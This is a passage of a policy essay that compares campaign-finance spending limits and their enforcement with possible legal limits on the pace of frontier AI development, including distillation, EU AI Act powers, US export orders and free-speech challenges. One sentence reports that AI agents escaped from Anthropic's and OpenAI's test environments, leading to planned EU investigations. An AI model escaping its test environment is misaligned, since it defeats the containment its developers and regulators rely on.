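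The EU could keep the exemption for universities and end it for frontier developers by applying it only below a certain amount of computing power. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a laboratory that ran 1,000 chips for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The drawback is that officials would supervise experiments long before there is a product, including experiments meant to make models safer. Companies might respond by doing the work outside the EU.

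### Models from other countries

A limit in one country does not bind developers elsewhere, and customers can switch to those developers. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

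These companies switched while no American limit on development was in force, so their choices are not evidence that a limit drives customers abroad. They do show that switching is easy, and a limit that delayed American models would give customers another reason to switch. Switching to a Chinese model moves a company's business abroad, but it does not by itself move frontier research there. In Gan's model, developers who face a slower rival also slow down a little.

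A government could apply its limit to every model sold or used commercially in the country, wherever the developer is based. Foreign developers would then have to comply to reach that market, but they could still build whatever they liked at home. Customers would lose access to cheap models, and other governments might retaliate. Only an agreement between governments could limit development abroad, and each would want to inspect the other's data centres.

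Even without such an agreement, a national limit might be worthwhile. If a fifth of the work it stopped reappeared abroad, the limit would still reduce the danger unless that work was more than five times as dangerous there. Nobody knows how much work would reappear or how dangerous it would be. The danger could be high if the foreign developers took fewer precautions, or low if their models were well behind the frontier.

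Downloadable models are harder to control than foreign services. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and no regulator can recall it. The House chairs warned that removing Chinese models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. Other companies could still use the Chinese models, and regulators would be unable to recall the new American ones.

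To cover downloadable models, a limit would have to apply before developers publish the weights, for instance as a test that each model must pass first. Researchers would lose models they can inspect closely, and small companies would lose models they can run without sending their data to anyone. If only the United States adopted such a test, Chinese developers, who already make the best downloadable models, would face less competition.

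### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also gain restricted abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

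Distillation weakens a limit on training compute, because copying an ability usually takes much less computing power than developing it. A law can cover the copy as well as the original. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for the copy cost more than $5 million. But someone has to prove where the training data came from, which is difficult when the copier is abroad and keeps its records private.

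Developers can also make copying harder by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each customer may ask and watching for suspicious patterns. Honest customers would get slower service and less privacy, and copiers could still spread their questions over many accounts.

Delaying a model's release prevents copying more reliably, because nobody outside the company can collect answers from a model that is not on sale. The delay therefore slows the followers as well as the leader, but the leader could use the model internally throughout. A limit on release alone could widen the leader's advantage in two ways, which is a strong reason to cover internal use in the same law.

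Congress took more than twenty years to ban soft money, and Parliament took seven to rewrite the rule at issue in South Thanet. AI developers could change their methods several times in a year. A law could let the regulator extend the limit to a new method immediately, with the extension lapsing after a year unless the legislature approves it. But companies would be less sure what the next year's rules would forbid, and an official could use the power against a company the government disliked.

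## Enforcing a limit before the contest ends

A regulator that can extend a limit to new methods still has to punish the competitors who break it. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders weigh their gain against the size and likelihood of the penalty. In a race, the timing of the penalty matters too, because a winner who is punished after the contest usually keeps the prize.

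Suppose a candidate has an even chance of winning a seat worth $20 million, and secret overspending would raise that chance to 60 percent. Overspending is then worth $2 million, leaving aside the cost of the extra money. The table shows the smallest fine that would cancel this gain.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed if a caught winner keeps the seat | Fine needed if a caught winner loses the seat |
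|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $20 million | $8 million |
| One in six | $12 million | None |
| One in two | $4 million | None |

The last column applies only if the decision comes while most of the term remains. After that, enforcement depends entirely on the fine.

### A regulator without enough members

Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, explains that no party may hold more than three of the FEC's six seats and that enforcement takes four votes. These rules stop one party from using the agency against the other. They also prevent enforcement when the commission splits three to three or has fewer than four members.

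The FEC had fewer than four members from May 1, 2025 through the end of the 2026 midterm campaign. By that May, two Republican commissioners had resigned, one of them to work for Vice President Vance, and President Trump had removed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, who calls the removal illegal. A third Republican left in October 2025 to run for Congress. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that this left two Democrats in charge ahead of what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

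The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, but never for this long. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the stalled complaints include some against Trump. As president, he therefore had a say in whether the FEC could rule on complaints about him, and he named no replacements until February 2026.

The FEC's *Status of Enforcement* (2026) shows that the agency received 119 new cases between October 2025 and June 2026, closed none and imposed no penalties. Its open cases must have risen from about 188 to 307 in those nine months, and staff reports on 157 of them were waiting for a vote. In the previous fiscal year, when it had a quorum for seven months, the agency closed 154 cases and imposed $1,045,500 in penalties, an average of about $6,800 per closed case, including dismissals.

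FEC staff can still publish campaign reports, answer filers' questions, process new complaints and continue investigations that the commissioners approved earlier, according to the inspector general's report *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (FEC OIG, 2025). Nobody at the agency can open an investigation, approve an audit, impose a fine or write a rule. In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a federal court that it couldn't authorise its own defence.

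Lawbreakers still face some risk because the Justice Department can prosecute campaign finance crimes without the FEC. According to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), a complainant may also sue the alleged offender directly if the FEC fails to act. Brad Smith, a former Republican chair of the agency, told NOTUS that "no decent attorney" would advise a client to break the law just because the agency lacked a quorum. But Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, said that candidates and groups were pushing the boundaries further than they otherwise would, according to Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026).

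The 119 cases in nine months amount to about 159 a year, close to the 154 that the FEC received in fiscal year 2022, during the previous midterm campaign. That doesn't settle the argument, though. Offences may have risen without more complaints, since people have less reason to complain to an agency that can't act.

Even with a quorum, the FEC was slow. Its average case took 502 days from receipt to closing in fiscal year 2025 and 852 days in 2021. A House term lasts two years, so a complaint about a winning campaign could easily outlast the winner's term.

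The Senate Rules Committee approved Trump's two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in a party-line vote on December 1, 2026 (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on December 7, five weeks after the election. Confirming both would give the FEC four members, two Republicans and two Democrats, so every enforcement decision would have to be unanimous.

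They would also start with a backlog of cases, about a third of which are close to the five-year time limit for seeking penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The FEC's chair said in Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair* that more than 450 cases were waiting after an earlier lapse in quorum, and that clearing 60 percent of them took a year.

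### A conviction thirteen years after the vote

France had a working regulator and a clear spending limit, and it was willing to prosecute a former president, but its penalty still came too late to affect the election. In 2012, a candidate who reached the second round of the presidential election could spend up to €22.5 million. Nicolas Sarkozy, the sitting president, spent at least €42.8 million and lost to François Hollande in May.

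The immediate penalty was for a much smaller offence. France's campaign accounts commission rejected Sarkozy's accounts in December 2012, and the Constitutional Council, the country's constitutional court, confirmed the decision in July 2013. The Council put the excess at €466,118, about 2 percent of the limit. Sarkozy lost a public refund of about €10.7 million and had to pay the state €363,615, the excess the commission had found. His party then raised about €11 million from supporters in two months, so donors in effect covered the penalty.

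The rest of the overspending became public in 2014. An events company called Bygmalion had staged the campaign's rallies and billed much of the cost to Sarkozy's party as conferences that never took place. The auditors had checked the candidate's accounts, but the missing bills were in the party's accounts.

A Paris court convicted Sarkozy of illegal campaign financing in September 2021. The judges concluded that he had kept adding rallies after accountants warned him about the limit, though they did not find that he had organised the false invoices. He denied wrongdoing and appealed. In February 2024 an appeal court sentenced him to a year in prison, half of it suspended. France's highest criminal court made the conviction final on November 26, 2025, thirteen and a half years after the election.

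If Sarkozy had won, he would have finished a five-year term before any trial, because a French president can't be prosecuted in office. The overspending charge carried at most a year in prison and a fine of €3,750. Losing the refund was by far the larger financial penalty, and it came fastest because the state only had to withhold money it had not yet paid.

### Taking away the seat

British law can unseat a winner who overspends. A losing candidate or a voter may challenge the result by petition, normally within 21 days, and two judges hear the case. If the winner or the winner's agent broke the spending rules, the result is void and the constituency votes again, unless the judges excuse an honest mistake.

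Judges have seldom unseated an MP over spending. They did so at Berwick-upon-Tweed in 1923 and Oxford in 1924, and no petition over spending appears to have succeeded in doing so since. Petitioners have to put up security for costs and may have to pay the other side's lawyers. Prosecutors can act instead, but they are slower. By the time the South Thanet trial ended, the constituency had voted in another general election.

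An election court can act quickly when someone does bring a case. In November 2010 judges voided Phil Woolas's election in Oldham East and Saddleworth, six months after the vote, because he had made false statements about an opponent. They also barred him from Parliament for three years, and his party won the new election.

Brazil removes winners from office far more often. A candidate who exceeds the spending limit pays a fine equal to the excess. If the courts find that the money amounted to an abuse of economic power, a winner also loses office and can't stand for election for eight years. The Movement to Combat Electoral Corruption, a Brazilian campaign group, counted 623 politicians removed by the courts between 2000 and 2007, including 508 mayors and deputy mayors. If mayors and deputies were removed in pairs, this affected about 254 mayoral elections, a little over 2 percent of those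 held in 2000 and 2004. Candidates thus faced a real risk of losing office, but most of these cases concerned offences such as vote-buying, and they predate the spending limits.

The main objection to removing winners from office is that judges overrule voters. In 2009 Brazil's electoral court removed Jackson Lago, the governor of Maranhão, more than two years into his term and gave the office to Roseana Sarney, whom he had beaten. Under the 2015 law that also capped spending, a new election normally follows when a court removes a mayor or governor. This answers much of the objection, because voters still choose the replacement.

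A ban on standing for office is harder to defend on that ground. In 2015 a British court removed Lutfur Rahman as mayor of Tower Hamlets, in London, for corrupt and illegal practices and barred him from office for five years. Voters elected him again in 2022, apparently knowing what the court had found.

The objection is stronger when a limit is enforced before the contest ends. Romania's constitutional court cancelled the 2024 presidential election two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, who won the first round, had reported spending nothing, while intelligence documents described a paid campaign for him on TikTok. The court acted in time to keep him from winning that election, but it had only days to weigh evidence that the public could hardly check, and even his run-off opponent condemned the decision.

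Courts can also be wrong. Fiona Jones, the MP for Newark, lost her seat in March 1999 when a jury convicted her over her election expenses. An appeal court cleared her the next month and she returned to Parliament. The mistake was easy to undo because no by-election had taken place. A severe penalty that takes effect at once should probably be reversible, in case the ruling is wrong.

### What the European Commission can do

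Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had powers over AI developers that resemble both the French fine and the British loss of a seat. It can demand documents and run its own tests on a general-purpose model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can require the developer to reduce any serious risk it finds. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, even if the developer's only offence is refusing access for a test. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

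The first cases may come soon. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents escaped from both companies' test environments. The AI Act doesn't limit how fast anyone develops models, so these cases can show how quickly the Commission acts but not whether it could enforce a slowdown.

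The Commission's record with other technology companies suggests that fines will be slow. It opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 under a law on online platforms and fined it €120 million two years later. Its case against Google over shopping search results began in 2010, led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017 and ended in the EU's highest court in 2024. An AI investigation that took as long as the one into X would end in late 2028, by which time a developer that built a new model every six months would have built four.

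Restricting access can work much faster than a fine. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with age checks, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. But ChatGPT's competitors were still weak in early 2023, and the changes placed little burden on OpenAI. A company would resist longer if complying meant giving up a lead.

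### A fine compared with a lead

The largest possible fine is small compared with the prize, as Anthropic's case shows. The AI Act bases fines on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $9 billion only at the end of 2025, so its turnover for that year was lower, and a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed $270 million. Using the previous year's turnover greatly lowers the maximum fine for a company growing this fast.

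A decision in 2027 would base the fine on Anthropic's 2026 turnover. If that is $60 billion, the largest possible fine would be $1.8 billion. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Even if Anthropic were certain to pay, the fine would deter it only from a breach that added less than about 0.1 percent to that value.

A lead of a few months could easily be worth more. The table is based on three assumptions: the lead adds 1 percent, or $17.5 billion; the EU accounts for a fifth of Anthropic's sales; and investors value the company in proportion to its sales.

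| Penalty | Cost to Anthropic | Chance of the penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine, on turnover of $60 billion | $1.8 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| One year without EU sales | Up to $12 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| Permanent loss of the EU market | $350 billion | 5 percent |

A one-year ban would cost a company nearly seven times as much as the fine, but still less than the lead is worth. The permanent ban would deter almost anything if companies believed the threat, but they might not, because European businesses would lose a product they rely on and the Commission would come under heavy pressure to give way. British election courts have a similar problem, because few people dare to use their penalty, so it is unlikely to be imposed.

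A ban that lasts until the company complies is more believable. The company loses about $33 million in EU sales each day and can end the ban itself. Such a ban can also start during the race, before anyone has calculated a fine. These are the main reasons market access matters more than fines, and they hold even if the lead is worth less than the table assumes.

A sales ban, like a limit on releases, does not restrict a company's own research. The company could therefore give up some European revenue and keep its lead, as a candidate might pay a fine and keep the seat.

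### Nineteen days in June

The United States has already taken leading AI models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) treats this as licensing in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

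The order shows that a government can act against a frontier developer within days. At the assumed revenue of $60 billion a year, if half came from the two models, nineteen days off the market would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales, nearly as much as the largest European fine in the example. The true loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing and some customers could switch to its older models.

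The order is poor evidence that a limit on pace would work. It cost Anthropic sales for less than three weeks and didn't affect its lead in research. The government also hadn't published a rule telling developers what to avoid. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported. OpenAI's caution over GPT-5.6 suggests that other companies took the threat seriously, but companies that don't know the rule may learn to please officials instead of reducing risk.

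Brazilian and British judges have to give public reasons when they remove a winner. The Commerce Department issued its order while the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Whatever the reason for the order, a government that can act this quickly and explain this little could use the power to punish a critic.

### Taking back the time

A regulator could penalize a company for starting too early by taking back the time it gained instead of fining it. In the earlier example, developers must wait 60 days before using a new model in their research, and the model triples the speed of that research. A company that ignores the wait gains 40 days. If a regulator later bars it from using the model in research for 60 days, it loses the 40 days it gained.

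The ban has to be longer if the company might escape detection. With an even chance of getting caught, a 120-day ban cancels the gain on average. With a one-in-five chance, the ban has to last 300 days, by which time the model may be out of date and the ban ineffective. Early detection is therefore more useful than a longer ban, which is a reason to have evaluators inside the companies. The ban would also have to cover any successor the company built during the breach, since otherwise the company could move its research to the newer model.

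This design is inferred from the arithmetic of the wait, and no government has tried it. Its main advantage over a fine is that nobody has to estimate what a lead is worth. It also spares customers, who could keep using the model while the company's researchers could not. The company's rivals would catch up a little, which may please a regulator who wants to discourage cheating but could worry one who thinks the rivals are less careful.

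Stopping the work is technically possible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI itself decides when to give that order. Amodei's November plan would give the government the power to block risky training, but someone in government would still have to be able to use it.

The FEC must vote before it can stop a violation, so violations can continue when too many of its seats are empty. Candidates under investigation have no strong reason to press the president and the Senate to fill those seats. An AI rule could reverse this by requiring a developer to get the regulator's confirmation before using a new model in research. If that regulator lost its quorum, companies would have to wait, which would give them a strong reason to press for the seats to be filled.

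Reversing the default would let a president hold back a disfavoured company by leaving seats empty. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting the confirmation take effect automatically after, say, 120 days, unless a court extended the wait. Empty seats could then delay a developer by at most four months, and a developer that breached the wait would still lose time during the race.

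## Defending a limit in court

If a regulator limits a developer, the developer will probably sue. In the United States, its lawyers could argue that the government had no power to impose the limit, or that the limit restricts speech. Courts have struck down most American limits on campaign spending on speech grounds, starting in 1976.

### *Buckley v. Valeo*

After the Watergate scandal, Congress capped almost every kind of campaign money. The 1974 law limited House candidates to spending $70,000 on a primary and another $70,000 on the general election. It also limited gifts to candidates and capped what one person could spend independently for or against a candidate at $1,000 a year. Senator James Buckley and other politicians and activists sued. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* on January 30, 1976, before the spending caps had applied to any federal election.

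The Court reasoned that leaflets, halls and broadcasts all cost money, so a ceiling on spending limits how much people can say and how many others will hear it. In a footnote, the justices compared such a ceiling to letting someone drive as far as they like on a single tank of gasoline.

The judges treated contributions differently from spending. A larger gift shows only slightly more support than a smaller one, and a donor who has reached the limit can still speak independently. Large gifts can also be made in exchange for political favors. Preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, therefore justified limiting what a person could give but not what a candidate could spend, since a candidate does not corrupt anyone by buying an advertisement.

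The law's defenders also argued that spending caps would make candidates more equal and stop the cost of campaigns from rising. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that restricting some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. It also held that the public, not the government, should decide how much campaigning is too much.

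Reformers who want to stop a spending race argue almost entirely that rivals' spending cancels out and is wasted, or that letting the richer side win is unequal. American courts accept neither argument as grounds for a limit. In Tullock's $20 million contest, capping each candidate's spending at $1 million would save the two of them $8 million in total without changing their odds, but a court would give that saving no weight. The only ground left is preventing corruption, which doesn't address a race between two honest candidates who escalate their spending until both are exhausted.

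The Court also assumed that money mostly follows support, because popular candidates raise it more easily. If that were right, removing spending limits should not change who wins. *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?* (Harvey 2019) tested the assumption using the ruling itself, which also ended limits on state campaigns in 26 states. Between 1974 and 1976, the average Republican share of the vote in state legislative races rose by almost 5 percentage points in those states and did not change in the others. Republicans had done badly in 1974, just after Watergate, and may have recovered faster in some states for reasons unrelated to money. But the results generally hold when Harvey excludes the southern states, and when she treats 1978 as the first election after the ruling. Such evidence has not persuaded the Court, which treats equality as a forbidden aim however strongly money affects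 votes.

Vermont made a different argument, that spending limits would free politicians from constant fundraising. This is about as close as any state has come to defending a limit as a way out of a race. In 1997 it capped spending at $300,000 for candidates for governor over a two-year election cycle, and at $2,000 for candidates for some state house seats. The Court struck down the caps by six votes to three in *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006). Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that the 1976 Court had already known that limits save fundraising time when it rejected spending limits. The justices also struck down Vermont's contribution limits, some as low as $200 per cycle, because challengers could not run serious campaigns on such small contributions.

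For twenty years the Court accepted a version of the equality argument for limits on corporate spending. In 1990 it let Michigan ban corporations from spending their general funds on elections, reasoning that wealth gathered in business could distort the vote. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) overruled that decision by five votes to four. The majority held that independent spending does not corrupt candidates and that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. Eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in the same case.

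### Trigger provisions

Some legislatures left spending unlimited but helped the opponents of candidates who spent a lot. Under a 2002 law, once a House candidate had put more than $350,000 of personal money into a race, the opponent could collect three times the usual maximum from each donor, while the candidate who had spent the money was still held to the usual maximum. Jack Davis, who paid for most of his own campaign in New York, sued, and in *Davis v. FEC* (2008) five justices held that the rule penalised him for using his right to speak.

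Arizona gave a fixed grant to each candidate who accepted public financing. Its trigger applied when a privately financed opponent and the groups supporting that opponent spent more than the grant. The state then paid the publicly financed candidate about 94 cents for each dollar above the grant, up to a ceiling.

In Tullock's model, such a rule strongly discourages spending. Suppose each candidate has spent $1 million on a seat worth $20 million. One more dollar from the privately funded candidate would normally raise that candidate's expected winnings by about $5. If the state gives the opponent 94 cents in response, the same dollar adds only about 30 cents, so the candidate stops spending. A trigger can therefore halt a race without forbidding any spending.

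Five justices objected to that deterrent effect in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a candidate who wanted to keep speaking had to help pay for the opponent's response. Each dollar spent by a candidate facing three publicly financed opponents would bring them nearly $3 in public money. Independent groups were in a worse position because they could not choose public financing. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law stopped nobody from speaking and paid for more speech. The majority also pointed out that, until shortly before the hearing, the state's election commission had said on its website that voters passed the law to "level the playing field".

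New York City's trigger still operates because it pays participants nothing extra and only lifts the spending limit they had accepted. A wealthy opponent could cite *Davis* against it, but the law in that case imposed different limits on two rivals, whereas New York's participants had chosen to accept a limit.

### The party limits of 2026

On June 30, 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, six Supreme Court justices struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The government no longer defended the limits, and the justices overruled *Colorado II*, the 2001 decision that had upheld them. The limit for a national party had been between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate and up to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate. For a presidential candidate in 2024, it was $32.4 million.

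Justice Brett Kavanaugh said Congress's original purpose, reducing spending it considered wasteful and excessive, was "a flatly impermissible basis for restricting speech". He added that Congress may not level the electoral playing field either. The only purpose the Court now accepts is preventing an exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of one. Influence, access and gratitude no longer count as corruption.

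The limits' defenders argued more narrowly that a donor who has given a candidate the legal maximum might give much more to the party, which could then pay the candidate's bills. Kavanaugh took this seriously but found that other rules already dealt with it. The law counts a gift to a party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it to the candidate, and parties have to disclose what they receive and spend. He also noted that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates and that nobody had produced evidence of corruption in those states. He wrote that the Court had "never accepted mere conjecture" as a reason to restrict speech.

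Kagan's dissent explains how the money would move. A donor may give a candidate $7,000 for the primary and general elections together, a national party committee $44,300 and each of fifty state party committees $10,000. The candidate can set up a joint fund that accepts all of this in a single cheque for $551,300. The state committees usually pass their shares to the national committee, sometimes on the same day, and the national committee may now spend the money on whatever the candidate needs, including rent and catering. The rule on directed gifts does not apply because the donor has never told anyone where to send the money. Kagan argued that this in effect makes the $7,000 limit nearly eighty times larger.

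Her account of the mechanism is hard to dispute, and Kavanaugh mostly answered it by citing a 2014 ruling that had rejected a similar worry. The two sides disagreed about how much risk of corruption a legislature may guard against before anyone has proved it.

Limits on contributions to candidates and parties survive, as do the disclosure rules and the limits on outside groups that coordinate with candidates. The richer party gained more from the ruling, although it freed all parties equally. Republican committees had $256 million at the end of May and Democratic committees had $127 million, according to the ABA Journal. Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* reported that the Republican committee that brought the case told its allies the practical effect was "asymmetric".

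### Courts that accept fairness as a reason

Canadian and European judges let governments limit spending to keep competition fair. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld limits on election advertising by outside groups, set at $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one district. Stephen Harper, later prime minister, brought the case as head of a conservative lobby group. Six of the nine judges agreed that Parliament could prevent wealthy people and groups from drowning out others, and that the government needed only a reasoned fear of that harm, not scientific proof.

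Fairness can also count against a limit. Ontario limited outside groups to $600,000 of political advertising in the year before an election. After a judge struck this down in 2021 as a breach of free expression, the province passed it again under a clause of the constitution that lets legislatures override some rights. In March 2025, in the *Working Families* case, the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down by five votes to four. The majority relied on the right to vote, which the clause cannot override. Political parties had no limit for the first six months of the pre-election year, so they could drown out the groups.

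The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar approach. Britain prosecuted Phyllis Bowman, who ran an anti-abortion group, over leaflets describing candidates' views in the 1992 election, because the law let an outsider spend only £5 on such material. In 1998 the court accepted equality between candidates as a legitimate aim but found that the £5 limit was in practice a ban. In 2013 it rejected, by nine votes to eight, a challenge by the campaign group Animal Defenders International to Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority gave weight to how thoroughly Parliament had examined the alternatives.

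### Is training a model speech?

Outside of speech, American governments may limit competition with the stated purpose of stopping a race. In the 1930s, oil companies drained shared fields as fast as they could because a neighbour would take whatever they left in the ground. Oklahoma capped their output, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1932. A business rule like this only has to be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The comparison with elections therefore fails if training an AI model is more like a business activity, such as pumping oil, than like speech, such as publishing a leaflet. The Supreme Court has not decided which it is.

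In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that choosing training data and setting a model's goals are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's, and that Americans have a right to receive what models produce. A contributor to the legal site Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expression.

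The opposing view is that a chatbot's answer is not one person's message to another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can name a favourite Beatle whom neither the user nor anyone at the company prefers. The law professor Peter Salib agrees, but adds that rules on tools people use to speak or listen still get some constitutional scrutiny. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares model weights to instructions that only a machine can read.

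Courts have some experience deciding when software counts as speech. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code, which programmers read and discuss, could be speech. It did not extend this to code that only machines read. The decision never became binding because the court withdrew it for a rehearing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

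A developer could still borrow the reasoning of *Buckley* and argue that a company needs computing power to build a model that talks to millions of people, just as a candidate needs money to speak widely. The closest precedent is a 1983 case about a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The state exempted each publisher's first $100,000 worth, so only 14 of 388 newspapers paid, and the Supreme Court struck the tax down partly because it singled out a few large publishers. An AI limit that applies only to three or four companies would single them out in a similar way. But newspapers exist to publish, while developers also sell models that write software, search records and design proteins. A cap on computing power applies whatever a model is for, so the argument looks weak, though nobody has tested it.

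The ratings in this table are inferences from these cases.

| Restraint | What a challenger could call speech | Legal risk under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for training | The decision to build a model that speaks | Low |
| Wait before using a new model in research | Researchers' access to its answers | Low |
| Approval before a model goes on sale | The answers customers would receive | Moderate |
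| Ban on publishing weights | The weights themselves | Moderate to high |
| Ban on publishing research | Scientific papers | Very high |
| Ban on certain outputs | The outputs | Very high |

The limits in the last two rows carry the most legal risk for a legislature. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a rule that classifies AI research as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think a requirement for approval before release is easier to defend because courts tolerate licensing schemes with enough procedural protection. The model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court let states review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to justify a ban and got a prompt ruling.

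Downloadable models fall in between. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, since nobody knows whether weights are speech. That seems sensible, because a deadline for the regulator and a quick appeal would put little burden on a well-run agency. The automatic confirmation after 120 days, suggested earlier as a guard against empty seats, would supply the deadline, although a court might want a shorter one.

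### Deepfakes and forced disclosure

In September 2024 California banned people from knowingly spreading deceptive AI-altered material about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued at once. In *Kohls v. Bonta* the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could harm elections, but the law also covered satire, and the label it required would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The ruling gives little guidance on limits on AI training, because California was regulating the content of messages.

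Companies can also object to what a law makes them publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California rule that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects. At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI made a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and also claimed that the law took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

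Disclosure rules for a limit on pace should be legally safer than the rule that X challenged. The date a company finished a model is a fact, and courts usually let governments require businesses to state uncontroversial facts about their products. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model might cause a catastrophe is more open to legal challenge, but it would be easier to defend if the company reported to a regulator instead of the public.

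### State laws and federal power

Mendez struck down a second California law for another reason. It required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, which conflicted with a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a principle called pre-emption.

An AI company that dislikes a state limit may therefore find it easier to ask Washington for a weaker national rule than to challenge the limit in court on free speech grounds. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to supersede state AI laws that his administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue the states, but overriding a state law takes a federal statute,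 a regulation authorised by one, or a court ruling. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Companies can also claim that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, since a California limit on training would slow the development of models sold everywhere. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. California was regulating what people sold there, so a limit tied to models sold in the state would be easier to defend than one on training elsewhere.

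### Licensing without a statute

The more pressing question for the federal government is whether it has any power to hold back a model. The executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic that formally covered only foreign nationals, but the company withdrew the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone.

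The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis is doubtful. Export rules let the department tell a single company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. "Releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

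The department's best reply is probably that foreign rivals could use their access for distillation. But export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, but its letter covered nearly all foreigners.

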